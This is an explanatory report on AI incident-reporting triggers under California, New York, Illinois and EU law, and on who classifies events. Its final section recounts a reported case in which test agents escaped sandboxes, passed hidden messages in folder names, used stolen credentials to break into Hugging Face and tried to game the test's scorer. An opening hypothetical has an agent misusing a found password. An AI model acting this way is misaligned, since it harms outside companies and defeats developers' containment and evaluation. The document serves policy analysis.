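# Who decides when an AI safety incident must be reported, and how regulators can check

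## What an incident report is and who makes the decision to file it

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority about a particular event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved dangerously. Public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety have had comparable notices for decades, but they are new for AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require developers to file them. The American laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models with the most computing power. Prompt reports are meant to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond" when a model's capabilities may threaten the public, according to the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53.

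A reporting trigger is a condition that obliges a developer to file a report when an event meets it. The trigger's threshold is the level of harm, risk or certainty that the event must reach. For example, a trigger about injuries could have a threshold of one injured person or fifty. Whether a report is filed depends heavily on who decides if an event has reached the threshold, which is usually the company that built the system. California legislators encountered this problem in August 2026, when an official of the state's emergency office told them that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

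The reports can be short. A Californian one gives the date of the event, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission treats reporting as a staged process in which the first report names a likely cause and the final one names the root causes. The paper also finds that proposed forms differ a good deal in how much technical detail they demand, and attributes this to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. A report that has to support an analysis of causes needs far more detail than one that only flags an event for investigators.

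### One event in five steps

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent overnight to test some software. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions on computers with little supervision.) The agent finds a password that someone left in a file, uses it to log in to an outside payroll company's server, and prepares a command that would delete the month's pay records. An administrator at the payroll company notices the login because of the odd hour and closes the account before the command runs.

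Nobody makes a decision when the event happens, but information about it already exists in two places. The developer's logs record what the agent did, and the payroll company's logs record an unknown user and an unfinished command. If the agent ran on rented machines, a cloud provider may have more information. Sidhu and colleagues write that information about AI is normally scattered in this way, and conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

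The next step is detection. In the example, the payroll administrator has detected an intruder but could not have known it was an AI system, and the developer has so far detected nothing. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when it shut out an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, as KQED reported. Developers have their own monitoring. Automated classifiers screen what goes into and comes out of a model, slower ones re-examine whatever the first set flagged, and periodic reviews of the logs look for failures that both missed. This monitoring has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers faults in running services in general, so it is only a rough guide to how often monitors miss dangerous behaviour. Detection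 depends on decisions the developer made long before the event about what to log, what should raise an alarm, and how many alarms its staff can check.

Suppose that a week later the developer's security team traces the login to its own agent. Someone must then decide whether the event meets the wording of the trigger. Under most current rules, the developer makes this classification decision. The developer also holds most of the information, though not always the part that the trigger requires. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten AI incidents through a set of reporting criteria and found a class of event in which the developer can observe the dangerous act, such as a model helping with a weapon, but cannot see any injury that follows elsewhere. If the trigger depends on confirmed injury, the developer has to classify such an event with incomplete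 information. There is also no standard method for classifying events, so two companies could classify the same one differently in good faith.

Filing a report is a separate decision from classifying the event, though the two can look like one. Legally, the developer has no choice at this point, because a frontier developer "shall report" a qualifying event to the Californian authority within 15 days of discovering it. In practice, somebody still has to send the form, and that person may be a lawyer or an executive rather than the engineer who read the logs. The form includes the reasons why the event qualifies, but SB 53 doesn't require written reasons for an event that the developer has ruled out. Members of the public can also file, so the payroll company could report the login if it learned that an AI agent was behind it.

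Finally, an authority receives the report. In California this is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which takes confidential submissions from developers and the public through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The authority has no information until it receives the report, and then it has only what the form contains. It must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, and it can pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

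### Writing the trigger and judging the event

The complaint that AI companies "decide what to report" can refer to either of two powers. The first is writing the trigger, which defines the events that must be reported. The second is making the classification decision, which means judging whether a particular event fits that definition. Under most AI laws, companies have only the second power.

The power to write the reporting rule can matter more than it seems to. While SB 53 was still a bill, amendments narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. After a change like that, a developer can judge every event honestly and competently and still have less to report. In the payroll example, the event is reportable under a trigger that covers any unauthorised login to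 an outside system but not under one that requires an injury, however good the developer's judgement. If the wording is vague, whoever applies the rule gains part of the writer's power, because they have to decide what a phrase like "materially increased" risk means.

There are four main ways to divide these powers.

Under a voluntary promise, the developer states in its own policy which events it will report to the government, then decides when one has occurred. SB 53 leaves developers some of this discretion. The statute defines the critical safety incidents that must be reported, but large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, write their own procedures for identifying and responding to such incidents. They must publish the procedures as part of a safety framework. They can change the procedures, but must publish the new version and a justification within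 30 days of a material change.

Alternatively, reportable events can be defined in law, with each company judging whether an event meets the definition. Existing AI statutes mostly work this way, including California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's law, which adopted California's definition. Every developer is bound by the same wording and cannot soften it after an awkward event. The weakness is that the authority learns from a developer only about events the developer itself has judged reportable.

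A law can also define a broad class of easily recognised events, require the developer to send a preliminary notice of a few lines about each one, and let the regulator decide which are reportable incidents that need a full report. The developer would describe our payroll login as "agent entered an outside system without permission", and an official would decide whether it was reportable. The company still has to judge whether an event belongs to the broad class, but that is much easier than judging whether a risk was material. Public health has a trigger that limits the reporter's discretion in much the same way. Gomez and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require notification of any occurrence of smallpox, however few the cases. The drawback of a broad class is that companies have to write many notices and officials have to read them.

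Finally, an agency may revise the wording over time. Either the company or the regulator can still judge whether an event fits that wording. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, is an example from outside AI. Its numerical thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a duration of more than 24 hours, are in a delegated regulation, a secondary rule that the European Commission can amend without reopening the main law. California has a much weaker version. Each year, beginning by January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the Legislature then decides. These definitions determine which companies must report, not which events they must report. The department must also consider whether outsiders can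 verify that a company is covered, but the statute doesn't tell it to consider whether they can verify that an event is covered.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

Whoever writes a reporting trigger has to choose whether it covers only harm that occurred or also harm that nearly did. The word "incident" does not settle this, because the two best-known reference definitions differ on whether near misses count.

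The narrower one comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, because of how someone developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. They list four kinds of harm:

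- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss, an event that could have caused the harm but did not, is therefore a hazard rather than an incident. The same document has two more severe grades of incident, serious incidents and disasters, but leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means and which incidents and hazards to address.

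The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documented AI failures and misuse, uses the broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A near miss can count, but only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system stopped it. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not usually count as independent. The database classifies risks that have not yet turned into events separately, as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) compared these to vulnerabilities in computer security, which exist whether or not anyone has suffered from them.

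Applied to four versions of the payroll example, the definitions give these results:

| What happened | OECD term | AI Incident Database term |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the records and staff go unpaid | Incident | Incident |
| The payroll administrator closes the account in time | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| The agent's own built-in safeguard blocks the command | Hazard (near miss) | Usually not an incident |
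| A researcher shows that such agents will use stray passwords, but none has | Hazard | Issue |

Even the second row takes some judgement, because the OECD definition might already count the login as an incident if it alone breached a law protecting the employees' privacy. The third row matters more to somebody drafting a law. An archive of harms has good reason to leave out an event that a safeguard stopped, but a regulator may want to know how often only the safeguard prevents harm.

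Neither definition binds a developer. The statutes define narrower terms, "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that none of the laws they compared defines "incident" by itself. Researchers who propose reporting systems often favor broad definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, covers events that "cause or nearly cause harm". International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. In the AI Incident Database, an "incident report" is a news article or other document attached to an entry, not a legal filing.

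### What a missing report can mean

If a developer files no report, the authority cannot tell which of four things happened. There may have been no incident. The developer may have failed to detect one, for example because nobody traced the payroll login back to the agent. The developer may have detected the event and judged it to be below the reporting threshold. Or it may have known of the event and withheld a report that was due.

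Better wording in the statute won't get an event reported if nobody detected it. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point when they describe three layers, in which reporting criteria depend on definitions and definitions depend on data about what anyone can observe. A gap in the data therefore weakens both the definitions and the criteria.

An event judged below the reporting threshold can be hard to tell apart from a withheld report. If the judgement was correct, the law worked as written. If it was wrong, the developer withheld a required report about an event it knew of, whether because of an honest misreading or a wish to keep quiet. Whether the judgement was right or wrong, the company would say that the event did not qualify, and only the underlying records could show whether that was true.

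The same ambiguity will apply to California's annual summaries. A count of zero would be good news if nothing had happened, but some of the other explanations would make it bad news. Public databases provide some of the missing information, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that its monitor collects events from news outlets and that these are probably only a subset of the total. The monitor would include the payroll login only if somebody had told a journalist about it.

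## Reporting triggers now in law

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. They differ in how sure a developer must be before the reporting period begins, how long that period lasts, and what the authority can do if the wording has gaps. The EU uses a different definition, and for the most powerful models it adds a voluntary code with its own deadlines.

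### California: four kinds of critical safety incident

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of size or profit. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training.

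The enacted text, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy, has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. **Weights.** Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
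2. **Catastrophic harm.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. **Loss of control.** A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

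The weights and loss-of-control categories apply only if at least one person is physically injured. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, neither category would apply.

The catastrophic-harm category depends on a second definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

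- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that a model outputs if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

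The text sets no separate threshold for how much harm the catastrophic-harm category requires. Since a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the natural reading is that it materialises only when harm on that scale has occurred. An autonomous cyberattack that costs its victims $900 million and injures nobody would then not be reportable under this category. A regulator could argue that the category covers any "harm" once a dangerous event of the right kind has begun. That argument is weaker, because "materialization of a catastrophic risk" suggests the whole outcome rather than its first stages.

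Deception is California's only reporting trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. The model must deceive its own developer, so deceiving a user or an outside company is not enough. The deception must be aimed at controls or monitoring, and it must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its coding skill.

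SB 53 does not define "loss of control", "deceptive techniques", "cyberattack" or "materially increased". The developer must interpret these terms each time it classifies an event, and the act does not expressly give any agency the power to issue a binding interpretation.

### California's deadlines, penalties and powers of revision

The ordinary deadline is 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer could count from the day an engineer first saw the event in the logs, or from the day a lawyer concluded that it qualified. The wording somewhat favours the later date, because the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, not an event that might be one. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) similarly describes the Californian rule as a duty that arises only once an incident has definitely taken place.

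The deadline shortens to 24 hours once a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure somebody. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, but not necessarily Cal OES. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm that has happened. The rule therefore matters mainly when one person has been hurt and others are still in danger, or when a model has deceived its developer in a way that threatens lives.

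A report needs only the items described earlier, so the developer doesn't have to name a cause, attach logs or describe a fix. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but SB 53 doesn't require one. The act also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Because the summaries don't describe particular events, they don't replace incident reports, though an incident inside the company might prompt a change in a summary.

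The exemption from California's public records law covers these summaries as well as incident reports. The Legislature said it exempted them because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before passing a report to another part of government. SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to publish its annual summary of incidents.

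A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't. For a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

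SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception does not apply to the reporting duty. A developer that fails to report an event because it honestly misclassified it has still violated that duty, and its good faith could affect only the size of the penalty or the Attorney General's decision to sue.

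Only the Legislature can change what counts as a critical safety incident, and the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations don't cover that definition. Cal OES can make regulations only on whether a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as California's. If it designates such a standard, a developer can comply with that instead. The federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them directly.

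Several versions of SB 53's wording are in circulation, so it is worth checking quotations against the code. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives a threshold of more than 100 deaths, which legislators later halved. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* includes loss of property under loss of control, where the enacted reporting provision lists only death or bodily injury. The act itself contains two definitions. The one in its Labor Code chapter, on whistleblowers, covers thefts of model weights that cause only property damage and applies to foundation models generally. The reporting duty uses the narrower definition in the Business and Professions Code. The legal database CounselStack has a copy of the codified reporting section that matches the enacted wording. OpenAI has called for the law to cover more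 events, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### New York: a faster clock and an office that can make rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The four incident categories and the definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) are the same as California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), on the legal website Public.Law, shows that they had not changed between April and the site's check on 14 November 2026. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and exempts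 academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The main difference is the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report after it either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty reported that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and that legislative leaders won the shorter deadline in negotiations.

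The better reading is that the clock starts at whichever of the two moments comes first. A developer might claim that the word "or" lets it wait for its own determination, but then the reasonable-belief test would rarely have any effect. If the earlier moment controls, a developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision, although it may still dispute when it had enough facts to support a reasonable belief.

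The reasonable belief test changes how certain a developer must be that harm occurred, but the trigger still requires the same level of harm. If a developer is certain that its model broke into a company and injured nobody, the test does not make the incident reportable under the three categories that depend on harm. Gluck describes New York's rule as requiring action even without confirmed harm. That is right if the developer reasonably believes that someone was hurt and is waiting for confirmation, but New York does not require reports of near misses in general. Gluck also says the RAISE Act requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but the final definitions do not contain that phrase.

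New York has the same 24-hour rule as California. Developers' reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. DIGIT must review the reports and consider passing them to the Attorney General. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

DIGIT has more power over the rules than Cal OES does. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, including for information after a critical safety incident. The section does not mention definitions, so DIGIT probably can't rewrite "critical safety incident", but it might be able to require separate reports about events that fall outside the term.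 A developer could challenge such a rule as an attempt to amend the statute by regulation, and no court has yet ruled on this.

From January 2028, DIGIT must also send the Governor and legislative leaders an annual report with aggregated information about incidents and any changes to the act it recommends. Unlike California's Department of Technology, DIGIT can recommend changes to the definition of an incident. Changes to the act may come sooner, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Hochul planned to explore ways of building on it.

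A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. As in California, the penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. Large ones must also register, name three contacts and update their details every two years, so the office will know which companies should be reporting to it. The state has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

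### Illinois: one starting point and two recipients

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. It repeats California's four categories and its definition of catastrophic risk. It uses New York's 72-hour deadline but drops the reference to a determination. The 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which removes the ambiguity in New York's wording.

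A report's due date depends heavily on which event starts the reporting period. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control on 1 March and disables equipment at a hospital, injuring a patient. On 4 March an engineer matches the agent's logs to news reports of the injury. On 10 March an internal committee concludes that a loss of control caused it. If the engineer's facts support a reasonable belief, the Illinois report is due on 7 March, and so is New York's on the better reading. California's report is due on 19 March if the engineer's finding counts as discovery, or on 25 March if only the committee's conclusion does. The developer could therefore have to report the same event, under the same definition, to one state 18 days before another.

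Illinois requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can sue over a missing report. In California and New York, the Attorney General may depend on another office to pass reports on. As in New York, penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's emergency agency can't change the definition. By January 2029, and every year after, it must send the General Assembly and the Governor a report that includes any recommended updates to the act. Illinois has no counterpart to New York's clause on additional reporting requirements. It also protects whistleblowers and, from 2028, requires independent audits.

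Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify critical safety incidents. For the first year of reporting, the state will have no frameworks published under its own law to compare the reports with, though California already requires the same companies to publish one.

All three states allow a federal reporting standard to replace their own. New York would still require a copy of every federal report, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that includes independent audits. If Congress or a federal agency creates a reporting standard, these clauses will determine which states still receive incident reports directly.

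### The EU AI Act: serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
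- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the American one in most respects. It has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an event can qualify without physical harm if it infringes protected rights. But it has no equivalent of the American deception category, so a model that deceives its developer causes a serious incident only if one of the listed outcomes results. Near misses do not qualify.

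Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the member state where they occurred. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include those for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

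| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. None of the three American laws has a comparable rule about preserving evidence. Under the EU Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must also report any serious incident it identifies, first to the provider and then to the authorities. The authorities may therefore learn of an incident from a customer even if the provider wrongly classified it as minor.

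Most of this is not yet operating. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the rules that identify those systems apply.

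The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft for consultation in September 2025. A final version may since have replaced the draft, so the draft's examples may be out of date. The guidance interprets Article 3(49) but cannot change it. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can do that.

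### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU rule that matters most to frontier developers is Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about the incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

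This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus's new dates for high-risk systems do not affect it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a €15 million maximum is roughly fifteen times California's cap for a single violation.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing deadlines. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign. Those that do can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must show it by different means. The deadlines for a first report run from the day a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

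| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, a model copying out its own weights, and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

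A reasonably likely causal link between a signatory's model and the harm is enough to trigger a report. The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns the signatory has found in its monitoring, which can include near misses, although a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

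The cybersecurity category is the most important difference from the statutes. California requires a report of stolen weights only if somebody is hurt, whereas the Code lists the theft itself as an incident with a five-day deadline. The category's legal force is not entirely clear, because the Code exists to help developers comply with the Act's duty to report serious incidents, and Article 3(49) of the Act does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer might argue that a breach that causes none of the Act's listed harms falls outside that duty. The AI Office could answer that a signatory has accepted the Code's category, and that a serious breach will often harm property or infringe data protection rights.

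### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments do not host a company that trains frontier models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined how twenty jurisdictions without such a company, including the EU, regulate general-purpose AI. They read laws, guidance and strategies provision by provision in four areas, including serious incident reporting, and recorded where they found no rule. The paper is a working draft with data as of 30 July 2026.

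Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The typical reporting duty came from an older regime for another subject and applied to the companies that regime already regulated, which usually deploy AI rather than build the models.

This changes who classifies the incident. For example, a bank may have to report serious computer failures to its financial supervisor. If an AI agent causes one, the bank reports the failure, perhaps without knowing which model was responsible or whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere. The model's developer could find out, but may have no duty to report anything. An advantage of such a rule is that the reporter is not judging its own product.

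Schwab and colleagues also found three gaps that Gomez and colleagues had identified when comparing SB 53 with the EU Act. The rules had no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate an event on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. The same gaps appear in places with and without frontier developers, which suggests that lobbying by local AI companies is not the only cause. Legislators may have copied existing reporting laws, most of which use harm as the trigger. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only what the rules contain, so it doesn't show how many incidents are reported under them.

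### The rules side by side

The table omits the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which is the same in all three American laws.

| Rule | Who wrote the trigger | Who classifies the event | What starts the clock | Must harm have occurred? | Who can revise the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident (15 days) | Yes, except for deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Legislature |
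| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | Frontier developer | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief (72 hours) | Same as California | Legislature; DIGIT can add reporting requirements |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Frontier developer | Facts supporting a reasonable belief (72 hours) | Same as California | Legislature |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | European Parliament and Council | Provider of the high-risk system; its business users can also report | Awareness of the incident (2, 10 or 15 days), or sooner if a causal link is reasonably likely | Yes, including infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Parliament and Council |
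| EU AI Act, Article 55 | European Parliament and Council | Provider of the model | No set moment ("without undue delay") | Yes, as under Article 73 | Parliament and Council |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts working for the AI Office | Developer that signed the Code | Awareness of the model's involvement (2, 5, 10 or 15 days) | Yes, though arguably not for serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, through a review of the Code |

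## Testing the triggers against real incidents

Classifying a well-documented event can show what a reporting trigger covers. The analyst first lists what happened on each date and what each company knew by then, because most deadlines start when a company learns of an event. The analyst then splits the definition into its elements and checks each one, since an event that meets all but one is not reportable. Changing one fact at a time, such as adding an injury, shows which element determines the result. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria in much the same way, asking whether each incident would have been caught, at which step, and on what evidence.

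The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test case because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator have all published accounts of it.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access and no way to contact each other. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages called Artifactory.

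Many of the tasks may have been unsolvable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they began leaving messages for each other in the names of Artifactory folders, and they used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

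On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, and they were soon running their own commands there. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It starts two days before the first break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems.

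METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. An unreleased research model powered most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, powered some. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They could already produce the flags by cheating, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

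### What each company knew on each date

The table combines OpenAI's two accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | Responders to an alert traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Nothing reported |
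| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and took it offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face | Its monitoring detected an intruder, and it cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public statement | An autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model |
| 17 July | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Same |
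| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in its research systems, with no known link to Hugging Face | Same |
| 20 July | Its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face therefore detected the attack first and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's call.

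The earlier alerts affect when OpenAI can be said to have discovered a reportable incident, if there was one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It's unclear whose knowledge counts if an engineer has seen something an incident manager has not.

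### The three categories that require harm

The Hugging Face incident falls outside SB 53's weights category for two reasons. OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes credentials, code and limited private data, but not a frontier model's weights, and no one has reported a death or bodily injury.

The breach meets part of the test for the catastrophic-harm category. A catastrophic risk must involve one of three kinds of conduct, and the agents engaged in two of them. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But no public account suggests harm anywhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach could qualify only on the weaker reading of the statute, under which any harm counts once a dangerous event of the right kind has begun.

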